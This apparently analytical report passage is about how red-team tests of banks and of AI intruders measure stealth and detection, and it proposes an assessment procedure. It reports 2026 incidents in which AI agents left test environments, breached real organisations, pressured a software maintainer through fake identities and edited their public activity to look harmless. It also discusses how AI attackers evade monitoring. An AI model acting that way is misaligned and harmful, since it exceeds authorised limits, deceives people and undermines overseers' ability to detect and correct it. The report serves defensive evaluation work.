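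An intruder who can read the defenders' incident tickets learns whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, and can pause or change methods in time. A red team can do the same when the control team tells it to freeze. A stealth assessment should therefore record whether the intruder could see the defenders' communications.

The regulators listed "common" gaps in 2023 and the "most significant" findings in 2025, so a weakness could drop off the list while remaining just as widespread. The table therefore doesn't show that firms fixed their logging after 2023 or started missing data extraction in 2024. The regulators also moved hidden traffic from one category to another, so a count of the findings under "detection and response" would include an extra problem in 2025 that they had already reported under a different heading.

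The tested firms also change from year to year, since a firm tested about every three years would rarely appear in consecutive editions. The 2024 findings apply only to the firms in that year's cycle. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* presents the UK results as a sign that basic security gaps persist even in the most heavily regulated institutions. That is a fair description of the sector, since the regulators keep finding similar weaknesses. But the results don't show that individual banks leave their own weaknesses unrepaired, because each year's tests mostly cover different banks.

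The firms' threat intelligence scores show why it is risky to read the series as a trend. In 2023 and 2024, firms scored relatively poorly on threat intelligence operations (collecting, analysing and distributing intelligence). In 2025, most firms rated operations as their strongest area. They may have improved, but they scored themselves, and the mix of firms had probably changed. One of the four areas was also renamed from "resilience" to "functional management", so the questions may have changed too.

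The Bank of England regards the high 2025 scores as a sign that firms have well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats, but its testers exploited weak detection in the same cycle. Both findings could be accurate, because the scores mainly concern how firms handle intelligence. Still, the contrast is a reason to prefer the results of an attack to a firm's opinion of its own defences.

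The 2023 edition is the most informative about successful defences. Some firms removed the intruder before an attack could affect an important service, and some employees promptly reported simulated phishing. The Bank of England also observed that firms with mature cyber security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. Measuring stealth would require this kind of comparison, but the regulators did not say how many firms were in each group, and they took their positive examples from individual findings, each of which may have come from a single bank.

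### Evaluations from other countries

In *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, Dutch central bank officials Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) describe how the scheme in the Netherlands developed from a 2017 pilot. The pilot showed, for example, that the authorities could save money by preparing general threat intelligence once for the whole sector. The scheme allows leg-ups for red teams held up by a strong perimeter, but the officials don't say how many teams needed one.

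By 2019, every institution that the Dutch authorities classed as critical to the financial system had completed a test. Because coverage was unusually good, a detection rate from those tests would have described the whole group, not a sample that might have been stronger or weaker than the rest. The published account contains no such rate. It emphasises trust between the institutions and their willingness to learn from each other.

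Danmarks Nationalbank's *Testing with ethical hackers continues in the financial sector* (2021) gives even less detail. The central bank and the participants decided to continue testing because of their "good experiences" since January 2019. The participants' senior managers discussed those experiences the month before the announcement, but the public received no figures.

*TIBER-DE* (Sinn, 2022), a presentation by a member of the German central bank's testing team, gives more concrete examples. In several cases, testers got in by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" ("Sommer" is German for "summer") across many accounts. Employees left doors open when they went out to smoke. Some identified intruders inside the building and then let them go.

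Sinn concludes that detection isn't yet defence, which supports recording recognition and containment separately. Even this example is ambiguous, though. An employee might have recognized the stranger as an intruder and failed to act, or might have noticed that the person looked odd but dismissed that warning after hearing an excuse.

*Study on the effective conduct of TLPT by financial institutions* (Kitahara, 2025) discusses cases of threat-led penetration tests (TLPT) that Japan's financial regulator collected from banks in its 2023 business year. Japan had no rule requiring these tests, and some banks had told their defenders about the attack in advance. Others left out the assessment of the defenders to save money. Kitahara warns that a test with forewarned defenders may not properly assess detection and response. A national average that included these tests would mix results from forewarned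 and unsuspecting defenders.

The evidence from all these sources is thin in similar ways.

| Source | Tests covered | How the evidence was gathered | Figures on detection, leg-ups or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2025 edition | 13 | Regulators' review of test findings | None; 469 successful tactics |
| Bank of England, 2024 edition | Number not given | Regulators' review of test and detection assessments | None |
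| Bank of England, 2023 edition | Number not given | Regulators' review of test and detection assessments | None |
| Hielkema and Kleijmeer | All critical Dutch institutions, number not given | Officials' account of the scheme | 6 to 9 months per pilot test; none on detection or leg-ups |
| Danmarks Nationalbank | Danish tests from January 2019, number not given | Central bank's announcement | None |
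| Sinn | Number not given | Presentation by the German testing team | 10 to 12 weeks of attack; none on detection or leg-ups |
| Kitahara | Selected Japanese cases, number not given | Regulator's collection of cases from banks | None |

Research comparing several countries focuses on how authorities run their schemes. *Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019) draws on a questionnaire answered by eight authorities and on interviews with authorities and a few private experts. Two of the eight jurisdictions, Argentina and Mexico, had no red team framework at the time. The study compares matters such as accreditation and the authorities' involvement. It can help a regulator design a scheme, but it can't establish how often defenders notice an intruder, because it surveyed authorities about their rules rather than sampling tests.

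Most of these accounts also come from people with a stake in the schemes. Kleijmeer worked at the Dutch central bank, which took part in its own pilot, and the Danish central bank was both the authority for its scheme and one of the institutions tested. Insiders like these are well placed to explain how the tests work, but they aren't independent judges of whether the tests succeed, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about detection.

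### Selected firms and changing red teams

Publishing more numbers would help, but it wouldn't make the sample representative. The UK regulators use CBEST mainly for systemically important firms, so the 13 assessments aren't a random sample even of British finance. These firms can usually afford larger security teams than others, but they also have bigger and older networks for an intruder to hide in. Their results could overstate or understate how well an ordinary company would detect the same attack.

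The sample is also small. Suppose the regulators announced that 9 of the 13 firms had recognized the intruder without help. If the firms were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 39% to 91%. Pooling several years would narrow the interval, but only if the regulators used the same definition of recognition each year.

The red teams also differ. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to hire a different provider for each CBEST, and the regulators will question firms that don't. A new provider may try methods that the previous one overlooked, which makes the second test more useful to the firm. But it also makes changes in stealth harder to measure, because a change in the firm's detection time could come from the new team. Rehiring the first team wouldn't fully solve this, since its members and tools would have changed and it would already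 know the firm.

### What confidentiality protects

A full test report is close to a set of instructions for breaking into a bank. Publishing it before the bank has fixed the weaknesses it describes would help criminals far more than researchers.

Confidentiality also encourages firms to accept demanding tests. Dutch institutions worried that serious findings would bring immediate action from their supervisor, which might have made them less willing to try a daring test. The central bank therefore placed its testing team outside its supervisory arm, though supervisors still receive a summary and the repair plan. In *We always work with code names*, an interview published by the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), a member of the team also says the separation helps create a setting where people can share information.

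Hielkema and Kleijmeer found that institutions shared lessons most readily in small, confidential meetings of experts who could choose what to reveal. Participants preferred speaking in person to writing anything down. This is a good way to warn another bank about a new method of attack, but it leaves no written record from which an assessor could calculate a detection rate.

Publishing sector-wide figures would be much less dangerous than publishing full reports. Criminals would gain little from learning that defenders recognized, say, 30% of attack steps across several years of tests. Regulators would need to be careful with breakdowns, because a separate figure for clearing houses might describe a single firm. They could reduce that risk by combining categories and by delaying publication until firms had fixed the weaknesses the tests found.

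A published rate might still do harm by becoming the pass mark that regulators have tried to avoid. Banks could seek easier tests or choose noisier red teams, which would improve the figure without improving security. This is a stronger argument against publishing each bank's results than against publishing a total, since no single bank would have to answer for the total.

The authorities already pool qualitative findings. Kitahara notes that the G7's 2018 principles for these tests make authorities responsible for identifying common weaknesses across the sector. *Closure phase*, an unofficial copy of part of the TIBER-EU text, contains a similar instruction for national testing teams. These teams may also pass anonymised lessons to the ECB's knowledge centre. They could count attempts, alerts, recognitions and leg-ups while reviewing the same tests. They would first have to agree on what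 to count, and in TIBER-EU they might have to go to the banks to read some of the detailed reports.

### The objection that tests are snapshots

Because banks change their networks constantly and TIBER-EU and CBEST test them only occasionally, a result may no longer describe a bank's defences three years later. Even by the time regulators publish a finding, the bank may have replaced the tool that failed and lost the analyst who noticed the attack.

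Regulators largely accept this, which is why the ECB calls the results a snapshot. They advise firms to use threat-led tests alongside other work. Kleijmeer and colleagues place these tests among several kinds, including vulnerability assessments and ordinary penetration tests, and argue that repairing the weaknesses matters more than treating the outcome as evidence against the bank. The UK regulators describe good security as a continuous effort, and the National Cyber Security Centre recommends continuous monitoring and active searches for intruders.

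This is a convincing defence of the tests as a way to learn, provided that banks act on the results. Some of Kitahara's cases suggest that they don't always do so. At some institutions, testers repeatedly found similar serious problems, and the security department stopped reporting them to management because they resembled earlier findings. Elsewhere, staff fixed a weakness in one system without checking for it in others, where later testers found it.

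The reply is less convincing as a defence of the measurements. Frequent vulnerability scans can keep a bank's list of technical flaws up to date, but they don't test whether an analyst would recognize an intruder. Ordinary penetration tests don't test this either, because they involve the defenders from the start, as Kleijmeer and colleagues point out. A bank could run such tests every week and still have only one recent measurement of how its staff respond without warning.

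## How current AI intrusion tests treat defenders

Most tests of AI intruders, like ordinary penetration tests, leave out the defenders or tell them in advance. Evaluators can run these tests often and measure exactly how far the intruder got, but only a few studies record alerts. Some unplanned evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents under test reached real organisations that had no warning.

### Attacking a network that nobody defends

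The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

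These results show how far a model gets when nobody tries to stop it. AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders and security tools, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The models also start with access to the network. In TIBER-EU terms, they receive a leg-up and begin at the "through" stage.

A completion rate from an undefended range gives little indication of how often a model would complete a defended one. Suppose a model completes an undefended 32-step range in 60% of attempts. If defenders had a 1% chance of recognizing and stopping it at each step, independent of the other steps, it would get past them at all 32 steps about 72% of the time (0.99^32), and its completion rate would fall to about 43%. If the chance were 5% per step, the completion rate would fall to about 12%.

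The model might also behave differently if alerts mattered. For example, it might scan the network more slowly and run out of its budget of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) before reaching the end. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. It also expects the most capable models to find undefended ranges so easy that the results won't distinguish between them. It plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In May it was still developing these defences, and none of the posts listed on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announces a result from a defended range.

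### Ranges with simulated defenders

Other researchers have already added defences to their tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some contain antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch. In some, an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

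The best of the six AI systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, completed 31.7% of the tasks on the test networks. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and regain access. But they also kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. The success rate doesn't account for these alerts, because it depends only on whether the agent placed a marker file on each machine. An agent that triggers five honeypots on its way to a machine scores the same as one that triggers none.

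Liu and colleagues measure the effect of help better than the banking schemes do. At the hardest level, the agent receives only the address of the entry point. A second level adds the network's layout, and a third adds both the layout and details of specific weaknesses. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose by about 15 percentage points, to 46.3%. Because the researchers fixed the help in advance, this increase is a reasonable estimate of how much the hints helped that system. Leg-ups in bank tests allow no such estimate, because only stalled red teams receive them.

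*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacking agent against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, and each of the following tests lasted an hour.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
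| AI agents protecting every machine, or one agent controlling them all | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers summarise the attacker's success against defenders as 0% to 55%, but that range excludes the tests with a single protected machine, in which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags. In one of those tests it captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, so chance probably affects the results too.

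The zeros are weak evidence about detection. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked incoming traffic to every machine before the attacker could establish itself, so the test didn't show whether they would have recognized an intruder. The block also made the servers unreachable, and a bank couldn't do this to its payment system without cutting off its customers.

These defenders were on alert too. The researchers told them to protect the network and gave them administrator passwords, a description of it and access to monitoring tools. In two larger exercises, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start.

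One of those exercises shows that comparing only detection times can favour the worse defender. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody defended the network. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker gained control of 45% fewer machines and progressed at about a third of the speed.

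Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that AI intruders can get unintended help. On a practice network, one team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 because the agents had looked up published solutions. For the larger exercises, the researchers kept the attacker and defender on separate machines so that the agents couldn't copy each other's instructions. An attacker that could read the defender's instructions would have a similar advantage to an intruder who can read a bank's incident tickets.

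Some of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the results, including the firm that supplied the larger exercises. This is a reason to want independent replication, particularly of the claim that AI defenders will keep such ranges difficult as attackers improve.

### Judging stealth from a transcript

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) score stealth directly, but they use AI judges instead of defenders. They started with 11 cases in which AI agents had made careless mistakes while looking for security flaws in real systems. In one, an agent found a secret access key and pasted it into a file upload, so the key ended up in the target's logs, and somebody replaced it within hours.

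The researchers turned these cases into 14 tasks that an agent can solve quietly or recklessly. Eight models attempted each task five times, for 560 runs in total. Three AI judges read the full transcript of each run and voted on whether the agent had broken the task's stealth rules.

The main score is the share of valid runs in which the agent solved the task and passed the vote. No model exceeded 54%. This score combines skill with stealth, so a model that solves 54 of 100 tasks, all quietly, scores the same as one that solves 90 but is reckless in 36 of them. Dawson and Wood therefore also report how often each model succeeded recklessly and the average stealth score of its successful runs.

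The judges read every command the agent gave, while a bank's analysts see only what the bank's systems recorded, mixed with the activity of ordinary users. A judge might therefore penalise an unnecessary request that no monitoring tool would flag, or approve a quiet login that a good tool would catch. One of the six categories the judges assess is whether the agent's private notes leaked into its final report. This is a sensible test of professional conduct, but it has little to do with whether defenders would notice an intrusion.

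The judges tended to agree about mishandled passwords and keys but disagreed about whether an agent had made too much noise, and noise matters more for detection. Even if they had agreed, they could all have been wrong, and Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with human experts to future work.

The researchers didn't tell the agents to be stealthy, because they wanted to see how models behave by default. A bank's red team, by contrast, deliberately tries to avoid detection. Clear instructions to avoid notice might have improved the agents' scores, so the 54% isn't an upper limit on how stealthy these models could be.

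### Tests on working systems

Lin, Jones and colleagues tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). Their own AI system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten people.

The network had real users and real defences, but its IT staff knew about the test. When the defences flagged an action that would normally have been blocked, staff approved it by hand. This was a sensible precaution because people depended on the network, but it let testers continue where a real intruder might have lost access. The testers started with student-level accounts and had up to ten hours of active work, compared with at least 12 weeks in a TIBER-EU test.

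In the study, people and AI agents attacked the same network under the same rules, so a count of each participant's flagged actions would have shown which were noisier. The researchers instead scored the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws each participant found. Their formula includes "detection complexity", but this refers to finding a flaw, not to noticing the tester.

ARTEMIS sometimes ran eight sub-agents at once, which may have made it conspicuous, but the human testers also ran large automated scans. Without the counts, we can't tell which stood out more. Lin and colleagues list the lack of authentic defensive conditions as a limitation and plan to connect their logs to defensive tools.

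AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, provides slightly better evidence about detection from a test of AISI's own research platform. AI agents attacked a separate copy of the platform that had the same detection systems. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that the researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

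A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI doesn't say how many actions either system could have flagged, or whether the alerts came from the successful route or from failed attempts.

AISI's security team took part in the exercise, so at least some of its staff knew about it. Knowing would affect an analyst's judgement more than the alerts, because a monitoring tool applies the same rules whether or not its operators expect an attack. The exercise is reasonable evidence about which tools raised alerts, but it doesn't show whether unsuspecting staff would have acted on them.

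The tests compare as follows.

| Test | Defenders present | Defenders unaware | Help given to the intruder | Detection recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | None | Not applicable | Access to the network | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Antivirus software, honeypots or a simulated defender in some ranges | No human defenders | Entry point, plus hints at two of three levels | Honeypot triggers and log warnings, not part of the success rate |
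| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | AI agents | No | Entry point | Flags or machines lost, and some detection times |
| Dawson and Wood | None | Not applicable | Neutral instructions | Votes by AI judges |
| Lin and colleagues | University IT staff and security tools | No | Student-level accounts; staff approved flagged actions | Not part of the score |
| AISI, cloud platform | Monitoring tools and security staff | No, at least for some staff | Researcher-level access | Alerts, without counts |

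### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes thousands of actions carried out at machine speed in the attack. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

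Hugging Face must therefore have recognized the intrusion within five days of its start, whereas OpenAI took nine days to link it to its own test. Dawson and Wood add that Hugging Face's investigators initially struggled to analyse the attack with commercial AI models because the models' safety restrictions blocked them. These restrictions could have slowed the response, but such a delay wouldn't show how well the agents had hidden.

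Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The organisations or Anthropic may have noticed the breaches well before the announcement, so the gap of up to about three months isn't a detection time.

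AISI also had an incident that month, and its *Incident Report* (2026) gives a clearer timeline. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The team running the test began checking within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI therefore took up to three days from the first unauthorised action to recognise what was happening, but stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

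AISI had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, so the alert came from its general monitoring. AISI could record everything its agents did, which a bank's defenders can't do with an intruder, but a complete record doesn't speed up recognition unless a person or an automated system checks it in time.

People outside AISI also noticed. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. When people publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. An investigator who saw only the edited version would have underestimated what the maintainer had seen.

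AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. It describes only one security alert, so it probably identified most of those 10 runs by reading transcripts afterwards. Counting all 10 as detections would be like crediting a bank with detecting attack steps that it found only after reading the red team's report.

These incidents can't show how often intrusions go unnoticed, because they became public only after somebody noticed them. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, which could reveal some unnoticed cases, at least among its own agents.

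### Whether AI intruders are easy to detect

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks by current AI models as noisy and fairly easy to detect. Some later evidence supports this. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues kept triggering honeypots, and traffic through Tor exposed the agent in AISI's incident.

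But defenders can easily detect an attack only if they look for the right signs. The basic alerting system on AISI's cloud platform flagged nothing, even though the agents behaved aggressively enough for a better system to notice. The Centre also made its statement before Mythos Preview was released, so it can't be taken as a judgement on later models.

Noise also helps defenders less if the intruder works quickly. According to *BlueSTAR*, intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to a second, and the fastest recorded took 27 seconds. If an analyst reads an alert the next morning, the bank has detected the intruder, but possibly too late to stop it from getting what it came for. Detection times recorded in whole days, like those in the invented bank test, would be too coarse to distinguish a useful alert from a late one.

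A threat-led test of a bank with an AI intruder would give better evidence. TIBER-EU's Scenario X allows for such a test, but the published CBEST and TIBER results don't describe one.

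## Designing an AI stealth assessment from these methods

A bank that used Scenario X to bring in an AI intruder would still learn mainly about itself. To judge the intruder instead, assessors have to reverse the design of the test.

### Fixing the defence instead of the intruder

If a red team reaches a bank's payment system unnoticed, the authorities can reasonably conclude that the bank's detection is weak, because they can take the team's skill roughly for granted. An AI assessment measures the intruder instead, so assessors need to know beforehand how good the defenders are in order to attribute an unrecognized intrusion to the intruder's skill.

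Nobody accredits defences for this purpose, so the assessors would have to measure the defence themselves. The most direct way is to have a human red team attack the same range under the same conditions. Suppose an AI model reaches its flag unrecognized in 30% of runs. If experienced testers do so in only 5%, the model is very stealthy. If they do so in 90%, the defence is poor and the model is much worse than people at getting past it.

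Lin and colleagues set a precedent for a human comparison group by testing ten professionals, although they didn't score stealth. Ten people give only a rough comparison. If five of them reached a flag unrecognized, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 24% to 76%. Each tester should attack a network only once, because people remember networks they have attacked, but assessors can start a fresh copy of an AI model as often as their budget allows.

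Assessors need to repeat each attack because, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out, the randomness in AI agents makes every run unfold differently. But repeating an attack on one network shows only how the model does on that network. In Dawson and Wood's task-by-task results, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded quietly in every run on five tasks, in no run on seven, and in some runs on only two. Assessors with a budget for 40 runs would therefore learn more about a model in general from ten runs on each of four ranges than from 40 on one.

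The defenders must also stay the same from run to run. An analyst who has caught the model once knows what to look for next time, so the model would seem to become less stealthy over repeated runs. Assessors can restore software to its earlier state, but with people they have to either bring in new analysts or randomize the order of the intruders so that the analysts' experience affects each intruder about equally. AI defenders are easier to reset, but assessors still have to freeze the version of the defending model and the rules in its security tools, which vendors may update remotely during a test.

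### A proposed procedure

Evaluators have tried or suggested parts of such an assessment, but none of the AI tests in the previous section combines them. The steps below are a proposal based on the bank schemes.

| Step | What transfers | What must change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the defence | A written plan with an actor, a motive and flags | The plan describes the defence as fully as the intruder | Preparation time |
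| 2. Appoint a control team | A few insiders who can halt the test | The team also watches for the intruder leaving the range | Monitoring for the whole of every run |
| 3. Keep the defenders unaware | Secrecy and a dated list of who knows | Assessors add quiet periods or hide the range among real work | Paid hours in which nothing happens |
| 4. Fix help and responses beforehand | The content, grantor and deadline of each leg-up | Every run has the same trigger, and some runs start with access | Extra runs |
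| 5. Log both sides | Timestamped records of attack and defence | The intruder can't reach the logs | Storage and synchronized clocks |
| 6. Reconcile step by step | Comparison of the two accounts | Outsiders classify steps without knowing who attacked | Skilled reading time |
| 7. Replay | Repetition of selected steps | Assessors restart the attack from a saved copy of the range | More computing and more analysts |
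| 8. Report the sophistication needed | The ECB's question about the attacker's skill | Runs by simpler intruders replace the testers' opinion | Baseline runs |

### Describing the intruder and the defence

The ECB requires a red team to disclose its members, their experience and their roles, and to report any change in its composition. For an AI intruder, the equivalent details are the model's version, the software it uses to run commands, its token budget and its instructions, including any to stay hidden. Assessors should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on. If any of these changes between runs, the later runs test a different intruder.

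The plan should also say whether the model represents a criminal's tool or a threat in its own right. If it imitates a known group, assessors can check how closely. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested one AI model in the role of five hacking groups in turn and compared the attack techniques expected from each group with those observed. A model told to act like a patient espionage group may still scan the whole network in the first minute. That result would be informative about the model but a poor guide to the danger from that group.

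The ECB treats a description of the blue team as optional, but an AI assessment needs one, as a recent result from AISI shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in.

The models beat an automated defence with known gaps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that automated endpoint protection was running, but the network had no security operations centre and no person or AI responding to incidents. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on its simulated machines, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive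 Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

### A control team that can stop the test

A bank's control team mainly protects live services. An AI test on an artificial network has no customers to protect, but the model may get out of the network. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the AISI tests that went wrong in July 2026 used deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse disabled. Testers measuring stealth would want some of the same conditions, because they can't see how quietly a model could carry out instructions it refuses.

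AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of the tests. Such monitoring would suit a control team well because, unlike its counterpart in a bank, the team can read everything the intruder does as it happens. An automatic rule can also cut the connection as soon as the model contacts an address outside the range.

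People still have to handle ambiguous cases, and the runs are long. On Zero Energy, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so a control team would have to work nights or suspend the test every evening. If it suspended the test every evening, the defenders would learn when the intruder was inactive.

The control team must not share what it sees with either side. If it halts a run for safety, assessors should count that run separately as a censored observation.

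### Keeping defenders unaware in an artificial network

People hired to watch a range know that someone will attack it. Assessors could make them less certain by mixing attacks with quiet periods, but even if only one shift in ten contained an attack, the analyst from the section on secrecy would still be 92% sure of an intrusion after a single strange login. At that rate, 40 attacks would also require 360 quiet shifts.

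Quiet periods are still useful because they reveal false alarms. A defender who declares an intrusion on every shift will recognize every attack, making even the stealthiest intruder seem easy to detect. *ZERO-APT* (2026) reports 100 runs of an automated attacker against a defender at each of three fixed intensities. At the lowest setting, the defender had a true-positive rate of 3.3% and a false-positive rate of 47.8%. At the highest, the rates were 49.1% and 2.7%. The stronger defender was better at telling attacks from ordinary activity, and didn't simply raise more alarms. A stealth result should include both rates, and testing at several fixed settings shows how quickly an intruder's stealth declines as the defence improves.

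A more realistic arrangement would hide the range among real work. Many companies pay an outside firm to monitor their networks. If a few of that firm's managers joined the control team, they could add a fictitious customer whose network was the range. The analysts would see its alerts in the same queue as other customers' alerts and have no special reason to suspect a test. This proposal has obvious difficulties. The staff would have to agree in general terms to occasional unannounced tests, and the firm would have to make sure that a simulated break-in didn't delay its response to a real one. The fictitious company would also need simulated employees who behave like real ones, including forgetting passwords and taking lunch breaks, because analysts may become suspicious if they don't.

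### Fixing help and responses beforehand

An AI assessment should apply the same trigger for a leg-up in every run, rather than leave the decision to the control team. For example, the team might supply an ordinary user account if the model has not gained entry after eight hours or 20 million tokens, whichever comes first. The time limit matters because defenders experience an attack in hours, and the token limit matters because a model's speed depends partly on how busy its provider's computers are.

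Runs that stall may still differ from runs that don't, so some runs, chosen at random, should start with access to the account. AISI plans something close to this. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will test models from both outside and inside the network.

AISI has good reason to separate them. A mistake in the range's router in effect gave both Astra models an unplanned leg-up, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, but these results apply to an intruder who is already partly inside. They don't show how often either model could have got in from outside, let alone unnoticed.

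Assessors also have to decide in advance what happens when the defenders recognize the intruder. Unlike a bank test, an AI run is cheap enough to stop at containment and restart. But if the defence is good at the perimeter, assessors would have few observations from deeper in the network. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection ManageEngine 2026* (2026) instead set an endpoint security product to detect attacks without blocking them, and so could assess detection at every step. It also separated steps that raised an alert from those that left only recorded data.

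Detection-only runs produce more observations for the same money, but the intruder never loses an account or has to adapt. They also include late steps that the intruder would not have reached against an active defence. A sensible compromise would be to use an active defence for the main result and a smaller set of detection-only runs to find out which later steps are easily detected.

The plan should also define what makes a run invalid. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a provider's content filter kept the model from taking any action in 50 of 70 runs. They excluded those runs and tested the model again through a different route. This was reasonable, since a run in which the model was blocked from acting isn't evidence of stealth. But assessors who choose their exclusions after seeing the results could quietly drop runs that turned out badly for them.

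### Recording, reconciling and replaying

An AI intruder's software can log every command automatically, so the red team's record no longer depends on testers taking careful notes. Both sides' logs should be on machines the intruder can't reach, so that it can't alter them. An agent in AISI's July incident edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. The two sides' clocks must also agree closely. When an intruder can move between machines in under a minute, a one-minute difference can make a response appear to come before the action that caused it.

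*Synthetic APTs* comes close to this part of the procedure. The researchers collected raw logs from both sides after each session and measured the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection. But they counted any alert, log entry or response as a detection, so the first detection could be a log entry that nobody acted on.

An agent may issue thousands of commands in a run, so counting each one as a step would be impractical. Assessors could instead agree on a few milestones before the test, such as gaining a foothold, reaching a second machine, obtaining an administrator's account and capturing the flag. They would then record what the defenders knew when the agent reached each milestone.

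In a bank, the blue team compares its own actions with the red team's timeline, although it has a stake in the result. An AI assessment could give the comparison to two outsiders who work separately and don't know whether a person, a model or a script carried out the attack. AI judges could make a first pass. Dawson and Wood used three judges, and each pair agreed on 90% to 94% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Matching an alert to a command is probably easier than judging whether an agent was discreet. People should still check the disputed cases and a random sample.

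The replay exercise changes most, because assessors can restore a cyber range to an earlier state, which they can't do with a bank's live systems. Suppose the model moves to a second server and no defender recognizes the intrusion. The assessors can restore a copy of the network saved just before the move and let the attack continue from there ten times, each time with analysts who haven't seen it. If the analysts recognize the intruder in six of the ten runs, luck played a large part in why the model first went undetected. The assessors could also add an alert rule and test whether it would have changed the outcome.

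Questioning the tester about their choices is a part of the replay that transfers badly to AI. A human tester can explain why they chose a particular route. A model will answer such questions too, but its account may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Dawson and Wood treat even the reasoning that agents write down during an attack as possibly incomplete or after the fact, so the commands are better evidence than the model's explanations.

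### How much sophistication the attack needed

The ECB can ask only for the red team's opinion on how skilled an attacker would have had to be, because nobody will repeat an attack on a bank with a less skilled team to find out. In a cyber range, assessors can repeat the attack with a fixed script made from public tools, then an older model, then the model under assessment, all against the same defence.

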